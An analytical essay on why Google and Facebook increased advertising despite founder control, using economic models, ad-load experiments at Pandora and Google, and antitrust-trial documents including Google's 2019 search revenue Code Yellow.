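# Why Google and Facebook intensified advertising, and what their history predicts for AI labs

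## Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Google and Facebook are the two largest advertising companies in the world. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998 around a search engine, and Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook in 2004 as a social network for students. The founders of both companies were wary of advertising at first. They also kept voting control after selling shares to the public, so outside shareholders could not force them to carry ads. Both companies still introduced advertising and kept adding more for years. The reasons are disputed, and they matter for developers of artificial intelligence (AI), whose chatbots have large audiences and high running costs, because these developers now face the same choice.

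Ad load is how much advertising a user sees, usually measured as ads per hour of use or as a share of the items on a screen. Monetization is the broader term for turning use of a product into revenue, which includes starting to show ads, showing more of them and charging more for each. A company can therefore earn more from advertising while its ad load stays flat, so higher revenue alone does not show that users are seeing more ads.

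### The explanations

The most familiar explanation is investor pressure. Shareholders, and investors the company will need to raise money from, want revenue to grow, and advertising is a quick way to grow it. Another explanation is competition. When rivals take the company's users, bid away its advertisers or outspend it, managers add ads to keep up.

A simpler explanation is that the founders chose to intensify advertising. They may have changed their minds about it, objected only to bad advertising in the first place, or wanted the money for projects they cared about more. The remaining explanation is the culture of growth teams, which are lower in the organisation and run experiments to raise a chosen measure of use, such as monthly active users. Where promotion and prestige depend on measurable gains, teams release changes that raise the measure to all users, and nobody argues for qualities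 that aren't measured, such as a page that feels less cluttered.

Investor pressure takes several forms, and founders can block only voting pressure, which is investors' power to replace directors or pass resolutions. Founder control here means having enough votes to elect the directors or defeat any proposal by other shareholders. Most companies give each share one vote. Under a dual-class structure, one class of shares, usually held by the founders, carries many more votes than the class sold to the public. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each, founders who own 12 percent of the company hold about 58 percent of the votes, and they keep a majority until their stake falls to roughly 9 percent.

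Voting control does not protect a founder from share-price pressure. When the share price falls, employees who receive part of their pay in shares become poorer and easier for other firms to hire. Acquisitions paid for in shares become more expensive, and the founder loses both money and reputation. Chris May (2025), in *Instagram ‘slowly dying’ as TikTok grew, Meta exec says*, reported from the antitrust trial of Meta, Facebook's parent company, that Zuckerberg pressed the head of Instagram in 2018 to meet Wall Street's expectations. Zuckerberg held voting control at the time.

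Funding pressure is the need to satisfy investors because the company must raise money again. It falls on companies that spend more than they earn, and it works through refusal: investors who dislike the plan can simply decline to pay for it. A founder with every vote and three months of cash is in a weak position, whereas a founder whose company makes a steady profit can ignore this form of pressure altogether. Dual-class shares, then, block voting pressure only. That Page, Brin and Zuckerberg controlled the votes does not rule investors out as a cause, although it narrows the ways in which investors could have acted. (Statistical studies of dual-class companies have tried to measure how much difference the structure makes.)

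### Ad load as the price of a free service

Economists who study media markets express the annoyance of ads in money and add it to any subscription fee. *The advertising-financed business model in two-sided media markets* (Anderson and Jullien, 2016) gives the full price of a channel as s + γa, where s is the fee, a is the volume of ads and γ (gamma) is the nuisance of one more ad. A free service has no fee, so its full price is γa. When it shows more ads, some people use it less and others leave, as they would after any price rise. The nuisance can also be negative, since readers of a sailing magazine may want to see ads for boats.

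Ad load can be a price without being too high. Anderson and Coate (2005) showed in *Market Provision of Broadcasting* that commercial broadcasters may carry either more or fewer ads than is best for society, depending on how much the ads annoy viewers, how easily one programme can replace another and how much advertisers gain from reaching an audience.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In its post-trial brief, the FTC (2025) argued that Meta had tripled the ads on Facebook and Instagram "without material reduction in use", and that this was a sign of monopoly because users with alternatives would have left. The FTC lost the case in November 2025. The court accepted that a higher ad load can amount to a rise in "quality-adjusted price", according to A&O Shearman's *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats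 FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary of the ruling. But it did not accept that more ads had made Meta's apps a worse deal. The apps had improved over the same years, and the court found that Meta's policy was to raise ad load only if quality improved, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. If use held up while ads tripled, either users minded the ads very little or better features made up for them, and outsiders have trouble telling which.

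Since 2013 Facebook has kept ads out of the newsfeed for a random 0.5 percent of its users. In 2022 Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered 53,083 people, some with ads and some without, between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, with a chance that the offer would become real (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). The median amount people wanted was $31.95 for those without ads and $31.04 for those with them. The difference was not statistically significant, though the sample was large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of $3.18, about a tenth of the median.

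Taken at face value, the result means that Facebook's ads bother its users little, or that benefits such as finding products offset the annoyance. Four of the seven authors work for Meta, and a fifth did during the research. The team also sampled only people who had used Facebook within the month, so the valuations exclude anyone the ads had already driven away for good.

### A small model of the decision

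Suppose a service has just begun to carry advertising. Let a be the number of ads per hour and T(a) the minutes a typical user spends on the service each day. With a fixed price per ad, daily revenue from that user is proportional to

R = a × T(a).

Dividing R by 60 gives the number of ads the user sees in a day. Without ads, the user would spend 60 minutes a day on the service. In the first quarter, each ad per hour reduces that time by two minutes, so T = 60 − 2a. Habits take longer to change, and eventually each ad per hour reduces the time by three minutes, so T = 60 − 3a. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The last column of the table shows a case where rival services are better and each ad per hour eventually reduces the time by four minutes.

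| Ads per hour (a) | Revenue this quarter, a(60 − 2a) | Eventual revenue, a(60 − 3a) | Eventual revenue with stronger rivals, a(60 − 4a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 337.5 | 281.25 | 225 |
| 8 | 352 | 288 | 224 |
| 10 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| 12 | 432 | 288 | 144 |
| 15 | 450 | 225 | 0 |

Raising the load from 10 to 15 lifts this quarter's revenue from 400 to 450, but cuts the level where revenue eventually settles from 300 to 225. A manager who chooses 15 has calculated correctly for the short term, since 15 maximizes immediate revenue, while 10 maximizes eventual revenue. Anyone who must answer for the next quarter has a reason to choose 15, whether the demand comes from shareholders, a lender or the company's own bonus scheme. A manager who gives equal weight to immediate and eventual revenue would choose 12.

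Stronger rivals, by contrast, lower the ad load that earns the most. If users have better alternatives and each ad eventually reduces use by four minutes, the best load falls from 10 to 7.5. A company that stays at 10 earns 200 instead of 225, and one that shows 15 ends up with no users.

A founder who dislikes advertising might treat each unit of ad load as equivalent to losing 12 units of revenue. This founder maximises a(60 − 3a) − 12a and picks 8 ads per hour. Eventual revenue is then 288 instead of 300, a loss of 4 percent for a fifth fewer ads. Acting on moderate distaste loses little revenue because revenue hardly changes near its peak. A founder with secure votes and a profitable company who still runs a load far above the eventual optimum therefore cannot easily claim to have been unable to afford restraint. Outsiders also cannot infer motives from eventual revenue alone, because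 the reluctant founder at 8 ads and the hurried manager at 12 both end up with 288.

A team judged only on time used would choose zero ads, since use is highest there, while a team judged on revenue in a short test would push towards 15. Growth-team culture therefore doesn't explain advertising unless we know what the team measures. Some measures mislead in less obvious ways. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) varied the number of ads above the search results in a large Android app store in Asia, over 66 days and for more than five million users. Showing six ads instead of one reduced the number of apps people installed through search by up to 5 percent. Yet heavier ad loads raised searches per user by up to 3 percent, which a team rewarded for searches would have counted as a success, though people were probably searching again because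 they hadn't found what they wanted.

The same study shows that the model is too simple, because revenue doesn't rise in proportion to the number of ads. Moving from one ad to six raised revenue per user by only 43 percent. Additional slots go to advertisers who will pay less or whose ads get less response, and on searches where ads performed badly, the extra slots brought in nothing. Anderson and Jullien allow for this by letting the price per ad fall as the number of ads rises. By their rule, the best ad level is where a small increase raises revenue per viewer by the same percentage as it reduces the audience. In the model above, that level is 10 ads per hour, where one more ad is a 10 percent increase and takes away 10 percent of the remaining minutes. If the price per ad fell, the best level would be lower.

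A company's best ad load can rise because its product improves. If people would now spend 90 minutes a day on the product without ads, and each ad still reduces that time by three minutes, the best load rises from 10 to 15 with no change in investors, rivals or founders. Anderson and Jullien also find that channels of higher quality carry more ads and still attract larger audiences. So a rising ad load at Google or Facebook is not in itself evidence of pressure. That evidence has to come from loads higher than the product could sustain in the long run, or from the reasons people gave when they decided to add more ads.

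### How long users take to react

The model depends mostly on the gap between the immediate and the eventual loss of use, and that gap has good experimental support. Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays ads between songs, ran a field experiment on its listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov circulated the first account of it in 2018. Goli, Huang and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024).

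Almost 35 million listeners took part. Pandora placed 10 percent of its audience in a control group with the usual schedule and 1 percent in each of nine other groups, which had three, four or six breaks per hour and one ad, two ads or an alternation of one and two in each break. Everyone stayed in the same group for the whole 21 months. On paper the heaviest schedule had four times as many ads as the lightest. In practice Pandora could not sell every slot, and the experiment covered only its mobile app, so the heaviest group heard 5.0 ads per hour and the lightest 2.7, a difference of 84 percent. (The paper's abstract puts it at "more than twice".)

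One additional ad per hour reduced listening time in the final month of the experiment by 2.08 percent and the number of days people listened by 1.91 percent. The effect grew slowly and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A 1 percent increase in ad load reduced listening by about 0.02 percent early in the experiment and about 0.07 percent by the end, so a test of a month or two would have detected about a third of the true loss.

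How people cut back helps explain the delay. Only 18 percent of the lost hours came from people listening for less time on the days they tuned in. Another 42 percent came from people tuning in on fewer days, and 40 percent from people who had stopped listening altogether. The last two kinds of loss hardly show up in a test that tracks what users do after opening the app. Google's engineers also found that users reacted slowly in long-term experiments on search ads.

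Reiley entered the trial in a public registry, as *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising* (2018), two years after it ended, so the entry cannot prove that the team chose its outcome measures beforehand. But the main effect is about 18 times its standard error, and a second experiment produced the same pattern. In *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, Goli, Reiley and Hongkai Zhang changed the ad load of more than seven million Pandora users over 18 months, and the effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilise. The effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. More ads push some listeners to pay for the version without them, so a company that reviews results quarterly could see the full gain in subscriptions while much of the loss of listeners is still to come.

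Pandora's figures do not show revenue falling as it does in the worked example. An agreement with the company kept Goli and colleagues from publishing a full account of costs and benefits, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. The group with the heaviest ad load had 38 percent more ads per hour than the control group and listened about 3 percent less, so it heard roughly a third more ads in total. If the price per ad had stayed the same, Pandora would have earned more from that group even at the end of the experiment. Its listeners reacted late but not strongly, at least within the range tested. The experiment therefore firmly supports the claim that short tests understate the damage, but whether the eventual damage exceeds the gain depends on the service and on how many ads it already shows. The app-store study contains a hint of this, since daily use was trending downward among people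 who saw four or more ads per search, and the experiment stopped after 66 days.

### Why competition cuts both ways

In the model, competition for users makes each ad more costly and so discourages ads. Theory mostly supports this. In the standard case, where each person picks a single platform, Anderson and Jullien find that more platforms mean fewer ads on each, just as more shops mean lower prices. There is also evidence that people move between services. When India banned the video app TikTok in 2020, time on Facebook rose by over 60 percent and time on Instagram roughly doubled, according to court findings reported in PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. Meta also paid 6,000 people $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and for both apps the largest share of the freed time went to YouTube.

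But people who switch so easily often use several services at once, and then the prediction can reverse. *Either or Both Competition* (Ambrus, Calvano and Reisinger, 2012) explains why. An advertiser who can already reach a viewer on one channel will pay a second channel only for the additional chance of being noticed. Shared viewers are therefore worth less than exclusive ones, and a channel loses less when too many ads drive them away. A new rival turns some exclusive viewers into shared ones, which can lead the older channel to show more ads. This is most likely where people who like one channel tend to dislike the other, because the older channel then keeps many exclusive viewers whose attention it can still sell at full price.

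Ambrus and colleagues checked this against American cable television from 1989 to 2002. After new channels arrived, ad levels rose in news, stayed about constant in a category mixing information and entertainment, and fell in sport, which is the order their theory implies. They had little data and call the exercise suggestive.

Competition for capital or capacity raises a company's costs. Suppose rivals are building data centres or hiring engineers, and a company must match them or drop out. It now needs a certain amount of revenue soon, even though its users tolerate ads no better than before and its founder likes them no more. In the worked example, a company that must bring in 440 this quarter has to go from 10 ads per hour, which yield 400, to about 12.8, and its eventual revenue drops from 300 to 277. If rivals for its users grow stronger in the meantime, so that each ad eventually reduces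 use by four minutes, the same load yields about 114, half of what the company could have earned at 7.5. A company competing for both users and capital or capacity is therefore under pressure to show more ads just when users will cut back more in response.

This kind of race overlaps with funding pressure, because a rival's spending pushes a company to spend more, and investors may then insist on a plan to cover the expense. A company with large profits can pay for the race itself without facing that demand. For a company that depends on new capital, the two explanations are difficult to separate, and anyone who claims that "competition" made it sell ads should say what it was competing for.

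### What each explanation predicts

Several kinds of evidence can separate the explanations, though each has defects. A founder's departure comes closest to an experiment. If ad load jumps within months of a founder leaving and little else has changed, the founder's preference was probably holding it down. But founders tend to leave when much else is changing, sometimes after a quarrel over ad load itself. Internal documents record reasons in people's own words, but many of the public ones came out in antitrust trials, where lawyers selected them to argue about monopoly. A manager may also cite a revenue target because it persuades colleagues, even if the real motive is different. The timing of ad increases is easy to observe but can mislead. A cluster near the end of a quarter suggests share-price pressure, but a growth team with quarterly goals would produce the same cluster.

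The explanations can also combine. In the Instagram episode that May reported, a founder with voting control passed Wall Street's expectations on to a subordinate when slowing growth and the rise of TikTok had become an "existential problem" for the app. A team with a target would have carried out any changes that followed. One can test such cases by asking which cause, if removed, would have left the ad load lower. The table shows what one would expect to see if each cause acted alone, with investor pressure split into its three forms.

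| Explanation | Timing of increases | Effect of founder control | When rivals arrive | When a founder leaves | Reasons in internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors: voting pressure | Around board elections and shareholder campaigns | Stops the increases | No direct effect | Increases begin if the votes pass to others | Board seats, shareholder resolutions |
| Investors: share-price pressure | After a stock-market listing, near the end of quarters, after missed forecasts | Little or none | More ads if the share price falls | Little change | Analysts' forecasts, staff pay in shares, hiring |
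| Investors: funding pressure | Before funding rounds and when cash runs low; eases once the company is profitable | Little or none while the company needs money | More ads if rivals drive up costs | Little change | Cash reserves, terms of the next round |
| Competition | Follows rivals' launches and spending | Little or none | Usually fewer ads if the rivalry is for users, more if it is for capital or capacity | Little change | Users lost to rivals, the cost of keeping up |
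| Founders' own choice | Follows the founder's changes of mind or new projects | Gives the founder's preference full effect, for or against ads | Depends on the founder | A clear break in policy | The founder's instructions, sometimes against staff advice |
| Growth-team culture | Many small steps, each after a test | Little or none | More tests if the team's measure slips | Little change, since the teams and their goals remain | Test results, team goals, promotion cases |

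## Google, 1998 to 2004: the first turn to advertising

Google began selling advertisements in early 2000, about a year and a half after its founding and more than four years before it went public. It was losing money at the time, and the founders had not yet set up the share structure that later protected them. A rival, GoTo, was already selling search advertising.

### The objection of 1998

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were doctoral students at Stanford when they presented their search engine to other researchers in 1998. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* predicted, in an appendix on advertising, that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. Brin and Page wrote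 that a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

Brin and Page worried about hidden payment. OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its search results, which they thought worse than advertising because users could not tell who had earned a place and who had bought it. Clear labels on ads deal with that problem, but not with their second worry, that ads would weaken the incentive to improve the free results. They had noticed that a major search engine failed to return an airline's homepage when users typed in the airline's name, and the airline happened to have bought an expensive ad linked to that name. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the revenue.

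In the appendix, Brin and Page accepted that advertisers would always pay to win customers from competitors or to announce something new, and they made no promise to do without advertising. Their remedy was a transparent search engine run by academics, alongside the commercial ones. Within months they founded Google as a commercial company. The journalist John Battelle, who wrote an early history of Google, returned to the appendix in *For What It's Worth* (2007), partly because he saw the number of ads in Google's results creeping up.

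### Venture capital and the first ads

Google first earned money by licensing its search technology to other websites. In June 1999 the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins led a $25 million investment in Google, and a partner from each, Michael Moritz and John Doerr, joined its board, according to the announcement reprinted in The Next Web's *Google's Very First Press Release* (2009). The two firms were to receive nearly 40 percent of the company between them, according to Internet News' *Google Gets Backing From Heavy Hitters*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report.

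In Kleiner Perkins' *Google*, one of the investors recalls that they knew the company had no business model. When Doerr asked how big it would become, the founders answered $10 billion in annual revenue. Kleiner Perkins tells the story to advertise its own judgement, so it may be embellished. If it is roughly true, Brin and Page already expected more revenue than licence fees were likely to produce.

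Google introduced its first ads in the first quarter of 2000. Its sales staff sold short text ads matched to the words in a user's search, and advertisers paid based on how often their ads appeared, according to Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

Internet share prices collapsed that spring. *The Legacy of the Dot-com Era*, a chapter in a history of online advertising, reports that hundreds of internet companies, which had been important buyers of online ads, failed and that ad rates fell steeply. The crash therefore made investors more anxious for revenue and advertising a poorer source of it. Google had some protection because an ad tied to a search reaches people while they are looking for something.

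In October 2000 Google added AdWords, a system that let advertisers write and place their own ads without speaking to a salesperson. Google had first tested it with about 350 advertisers for roughly a month, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land. The new ads ran to the right of the search results and cost $10 to $15 per thousand views, while the older premium ads stayed above the results, according to Internet News' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000).

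The figures below come from the 2004 filing. Revenue excludes the share of advertisers' payments that Google passed on to partner websites.

| Period | Revenue ($ million) | Net profit or loss ($ million) | Cash and short-term investments at end of period ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.2 | −6.1 | 20.0 |
| 2000 | 19.1 | −14.7 | 19.1 |
| 2001 | 86.4 | 7.0 | 33.6 |
| 2002 | 347.8 | 99.7 | 146.3 |
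| 2003 | 961.9 | 105.6 | 334.7 |
| First quarter of 2004 | 389.6 | 64.0 | 454.9 |

Profit barely rose in 2003 because Google booked $229 million in costs for shares and options granted to staff, which it could not deduct from its taxable income.

At the end of 2000, Google had enough cash for about 16 months at that year's rate of loss, which was uncomfortable but well short of an emergency. Its cash had hardly fallen during the year, and the change in its balance sheet implies that it raised about $19 million in new equity. Investors had not abandoned the company, though some of that money may have arrived before the crash.

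Licensing could not have supported Google at the size it had reached. In 2001 licences and other non-advertising sources brought in $19.5 million, against total costs of $75.5 million. Even without sales and marketing or share-based pay, costs would have been about $43 million. To avoid ads, the founders would have had to run a much smaller company, charge users or keep raising money in a bad market.

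### Overture's auction and Google's version

Bill Gross launched GoTo, which was renamed Overture in 2001, in 1998. It sold places in its search results. Advertisers bid on search terms, GoTo listed them in order of bid, and they paid only when a user clicked their listing. This was close to the OpenText practice that Brin and Page had condemned, but GoTo set the price by auction. In 2000 GoTo also began supplying its paid listings to other sites, as Search Engine Land's *2000 In Review* recounts.

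Google adopted payment per click in February 2002 but kept the ads apart from the search results. Google (2002) announced that an ad's position would depend on both the advertiser's bid and the rate at which users clicked on the ad, so the highest bidder would no longer be sure of the top place.

Suppose advertiser A bids $1.00 per click and 1 percent of the people who see its ad click on it. Advertiser B bids 50 cents, and 4 percent click. Overture would put A first, but Google would put B first, because a thousand views of B's ad produce 40 clicks, worth $20 at B's bid, while a thousand views of A's ad produce 10 clicks, worth $10 at A's bid. Google also charged each advertiser only the lowest price that kept its position, which for B is about 25 cents, since 40 clicks at 25 cents match A's $10. Because of this discount, the whole gain in this example goes to B, which gets more clicks at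 half its bid and has good reason to buy more ads.

The ranking served both the founders' taste and the company's income. An ad that nobody clicks annoys users and, under payment per click, earns nothing, so Google had a financial reason to remove it. But payment per click made the airline problem worse. When advertisers paid for views, Google earned money even if the user then clicked on a free result, but now it earned nothing from an ad if a good free result drew the user away.

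In May 2002 AOL, then the largest internet access provider in the United States, dropped Overture and chose Google to supply its search ads. Google passed most of the advertisers' payments on to its partner sites and guaranteed some of them a minimum amount, so it could lose money if the ads did badly. The AOL contract hurt Overture and gave Google's ads a much wider audience, but partner sites contributed only $12.3 million of Google's $319.3 million in advertising revenue that year, and the rest came from Google's own pages.

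Overture sued Google for patent infringement in April 2002. Yahoo bought Overture in 2003 and settled the case in August 2004 in return for Google shares. Google clearly learned from Overture, but that can explain only part of its success, because Google made its first annual profit in 2001, while its advertisers were still paying for views. Payment per click fits the later growth much better, since quarterly revenue more than tripled during 2002, from $41.9 million to $136.5 million.

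### Why the founders accepted advertising

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, gives the best-known account of investor pressure in *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance* (2019). She writes that the crash of April 2000 frightened Google's investors, that some threatened to withdraw their support, and that Doerr and Moritz grew frustrated with the founders' slow progress. Late that year, by her account, Brin and Page dropped their opposition to advertising and told the small AdWords team to find ways to make more money. The company then began to target ads using records of people's searches, which it had previously used only to improve the product.

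Zuboff had no inside access, and she stresses how secretive Google is. Her article relies on press reports, a patent application and articles by Google's chief economist. She also quotes Steven Levy, the journalist who wrote *In the Plex* (2011), as saying that the venture capitalists "were screaming bloody murder".

Several details in Zuboff's account don't fit the record. Google ran its first ads in the first quarter of 2000, before the April crash, and was selling AdWords by October. She mentions early sponsored ads but treats them as marginal, and she said in a CoinDesk interview, *Radical Indifference*, that the founders had previously rejected advertising. She also says that Google hired Eric Schmidt, the experienced manager its investors wanted, in 2002, and she links his cost-cutting to a threat to its fund-raising. According to the founders' letter to shareholders, Schmidt joined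 in 2001. The date matters because Google earned almost $100 million in 2002 and had little need to raise funds.

Zuboff's claim about targeting is also too strong for these years. She writes that Google stopped linking ads to search terms and aimed them at particular individuals, and she cites a 2003 patent application. A patent application shows what engineers had devised, which may differ from what the company was running. In April 2004 Google still described its ads as targeted to search results or to the content of web pages. Google also did not invent advertising based on tracking people. *The Legacy of the Dot-com Era* describes companies that were already doing this before the crash. In *Big Tech Is Watching and Being Watched* (2019), a review of Zuboff's book, the economist William Janeway called her framework "highly abstract".

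The accounts by Levy, Ken Auletta (*Googled*, 2009) and Battelle (*The Search*, 2005) are based on interviews, and give more weight to the founders' search for a kind of advertising they could accept and to Overture's proof that search ads could make money. Levy had the closest view because he spent much of three years inside the company, according to Swift's *An inside look at the Googleplex* (2011). Auletta interviewed Google's executives and people in the media businesses it disrupted, and Battelle interviewed the founders and others in the search industry, including Gross.

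Interviews can show who designed what. Levy, for example, credits the 2002 auction largely to two employees, Salar Kamangar and Eric Veach. But people who got rich from a decision tend to remember it as principled, and a company that gives a writer unusual access has some influence over who he meets.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, since Levy himself reports the investors' anger. Funding pressure explains why Google needed revenue by about 2000, with or without a crash. The founders' taste explains why the ads were text only, labelled and separate from the results. The crash probably made the founders hurry, but it was not the origin of the policy.

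Funding pressure is a poor explanation for the later expansion, because Google was already profitable in 2001 and its advertising revenue still grew from $66.9 million that year to $916.6 million in 2003. Google attributed the 2003 growth mainly to more clicks and more ads displayed, with higher prices contributing little. The number of searches was also growing, so these figures do not show whether the typical user saw more ads per search.

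### The share offering of 2004

Google filed to sell shares to the public in April 2004, and trading began on 19 August. Investors had held considerable power until then. Half of the six directors Google listed in November 2002 had come to the company as investors: Doerr, Moritz and Ram Shriram, an early backer. The others were Brin, Page and Schmidt.

The public bought Class A shares with one vote each. Existing holders, including the venture firms, had Class B shares with ten votes each and the same claim on profits, so at first the structure did not favour the founders alone. But Class B shares turned into Class A when their owners sold them on the market, so the founders' share of the votes would grow as early investors cashed out. In a letter at the front of the filing, Page wrote on behalf of both founders that the arrangement would leave "our team, especially Sergey and me" with significant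 control. He cited the New York Times Company and the Washington Post Company, where similar structures had protected serious journalism from swings in quarterly results.

The letter contains two sets of promises that bear on advertising:

- Google would not give earnings guidance, meaning public forecasts of its quarterly profit, and would sacrifice short-term results when this served shareholders in the long run. Page compared managers distracted by short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scale every half hour.
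- Google would not accept payment for search results, for inclusion in them or for more frequent updating. It would label ads clearly and work to make them relevant, as a newspaper keeps its articles separate from its advertisements.

These promises address the 1998 worry about hidden payment, but they do not limit the number of ads. They also do not address the airline problem, because a search engine can neglect its free results without selling places in them. The refusal to give guidance covered only forecasts to the market. Managers could still set internal quarterly targets, and a shortfall against such targets caused a revenue emergency in 2019. Battelle (2004), who had been through a failed share offering at the magazine *Wired*, warned when the letter appeared that high-minded claims to reinvent business rarely come true.

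Page also wrote that Google's investors had been "patient and willing to stay", which fits poorly with Levy's account of screaming venture capitalists. But Page was explaining why the company had been able to put off a stock-market listing, and he was addressing people he hoped would buy shares, so the sentence is weak evidence of the investors' mood in 2000.

Advertising already supplied 96 percent of Google's revenue when the company went public, so the ten-vote shares cannot explain why it started selling ads. The earlier absence of those shares cannot explain it either, because there is no sign that the investors ever had to use their votes. The ten-vote shares gave the founders lasting control over a company that already depended on advertising.

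## Google, 2015 to 2020: quarterly targets in a founder-controlled company

In 2015 Google's advertising engineers reported that they had cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about half. In 2019 its advertising executives declared an emergency over search revenue and pressed other teams to help. Brin and Page held a majority of the votes both times, so the share structure cannot explain why Google went from cutting ads to pushing for more revenue.

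### Measuring ads blindness

The cut came out of research on what Google calls ads blindness, in which people who keep seeing poor ads become less willing to click on any ad. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who all worked in Google's search ads group, explained how they measured the effect.

In an ordinary test, group A sees the usual page and group B sees a changed page, which might carry more ads. Suppose group B clicks on ads 10 percent more than group A at first, and 8 percent more after three months. The drop could come from users learning to click on ads less, but the season or some other change to the system could also have caused it. Learned effects are small, and the effects of seasons and system changes are often larger. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for these larger effects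 with a statistical model.

They solved this by putting both groups back on page A when the test ended. Everyone then sees the same page, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people saw earlier. If the former group B now clicks on ads 2 percent less, that difference measures the blindness. But this method gives no result until the test is over, typically after about three months. So each day they also picked a new group of users who normally saw page A and showed them page B for that day only. These users see the same ads as group B without the long exposure, so the difference in how often the two groups click shows how far the blindness has developed.

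Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and roughly the same learning rate fitted all ten. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traced the size of the effect to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, judged by the relevance of the ad and the page it led to. Google tracked browsers through cookies, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, but that would not explain why ad quality predicted the results. Google found that the effects on phones were still growing after many weeks, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of long experiments in industry.

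Pandora measured the loss from listeners who tuned in less or left, whereas Google users who develop ad blindness can go on searching and ignore the ads. Suppose extra ads raise total ad clicks by 5 percent at first, and blindness eventually reduces clicks per ad by 6 percent. Clicks then settle at 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 of their old level, a loss of 1.3 percent, even though nobody has left.

Google used the research twice. In 2011 it changed the auction to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking an ad. Later it reduced mobile ad load by about 50 percent over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They published no revenue figures, and they were describing their own employer's success. If they are right, Google had been showing more ads than was profitable in the long run, and it could cut them without giving up long-run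 profit or needing a founder's order. But fewer ads usually means less revenue at first, so a team judged only on the current quarter's results would probably not have reduced them.

### A fourth ad and a 20 percent target

In the year the research appeared, Google decided to test a fourth ad above its search results, where the limit had been three. Some employees objected that this could lower the quality of the results, according to The Star's *Google search upgrades make it harder for websites to win traffic* (2020). One unnamed person told the reporters that Google overrode the employees because it was under pressure to meet Wall Street's growth expectations. Ben Gomes, Google's head of search until 2020, confirmed the increase under oath, but the account of Google's motive comes only from that unnamed person.

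The evidence for an internal target is better. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's advertising business, confirmed at the government's antitrust trial over search that the search ads team met a goal of roughly 20 percent revenue growth throughout 2010–2018. His testimony appears in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*, a set of slides that quotes Google's documents and witnesses to prove a monopoly. Another slide reproduces an internal presentation from 2018, in which Google's staff attributed most revenue growth to higher revenue per search, with the number of searches contributing less.

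A fixed growth target becomes harder on users and advertisers as a product matures. If searches grow by 12 percent, revenue per search must rise by 7 percent for total revenue to grow by 20 percent. If growth in searches slows to 5 percent, revenue per search must rise by 14 percent.

Some of Google's staff thought the target had become too demanding. In October 2018, Carlos Kirjner, who worked in finance, warned Raghavan that finance considered the next year's revenue plan conservative (Raghavan and Kirjner, 2018, *a few thoughts about tomorrow's meeting*). The revenue team expected about $2 billion more than the plan required. Raghavan called the idea that the plan was too easy "laughably off". He wrote that many engineers and product managers were leaving because they thought Google only claimed to care about users while squeezing out revenue. Some felt that managers held them to a "20%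 bar", which pushed them into changes to the user experience that they would not have considered two years earlier. Raghavan was preparing to argue for more staff, so he had a reason to emphasize the strain. Kirjner nevertheless took the point seriously and said they should discuss whether Google was pushing too hard.

### The Code Yellow of February 2019

A code yellow is Google's name for a problem that needs urgent attention. On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, a vice president in the ads business, and a colleague who signed as Shiv declared one for search revenue. The announcement comes from Fisher and Dischler (2019), in *search revenue code yellow*. Daily revenue had been weak, Dischler wrote, and Google would probably end the quarter "significantly behind". He gave three causes:

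- The number of searches was growing much more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers, and Google's own browser, Chrome, might be partly responsible.
- Changes designed to raise revenue were reaching users slightly later than in the previous year.
- Several advertisers and industries, including financial services and cars, were weak.

Dischler asked the Search and Chrome teams each to put one person in charge of finding out why searches had slowed. A core group would meet three times a week until revenue had matched the forecast for at least a week and the revenue launches were on schedule. He did not mention the share price, investors or sales staff's pay, but he warned colleagues that this was "material non-public information", the legal term for news that could move the share price. He also asked them not to spread it because Google prided itself on not making its teams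 worry about revenue.

The search team was already under pressure to set goals that matched the revenue plan. At a meeting on 1 February, finance staff had asked it to raise its goals for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany by three to four million, about 0.2 percent of a headline goal of 1.85 billion. Shashi Thakur, a senior search engineer, replied that he had no way to produce a precise number of users, and that the founders had had good reason to separate search from ads.

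Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019) argued over the demand for several days in *Getting ridiculous*. Nick Fox, who led product management for search, compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The ads team was raising the price systematically and thought the search team was doing too little to raise quantity. Fox preferred the search team's approach. He wrote that the ads team's approach led to things like "2.5 screens of ads" on mobile searches, but also to strong revenue growth. If he was right, the restraint of a few years earlier had not lasted, although the screen space that ads fill is a different measure from the number of ads.

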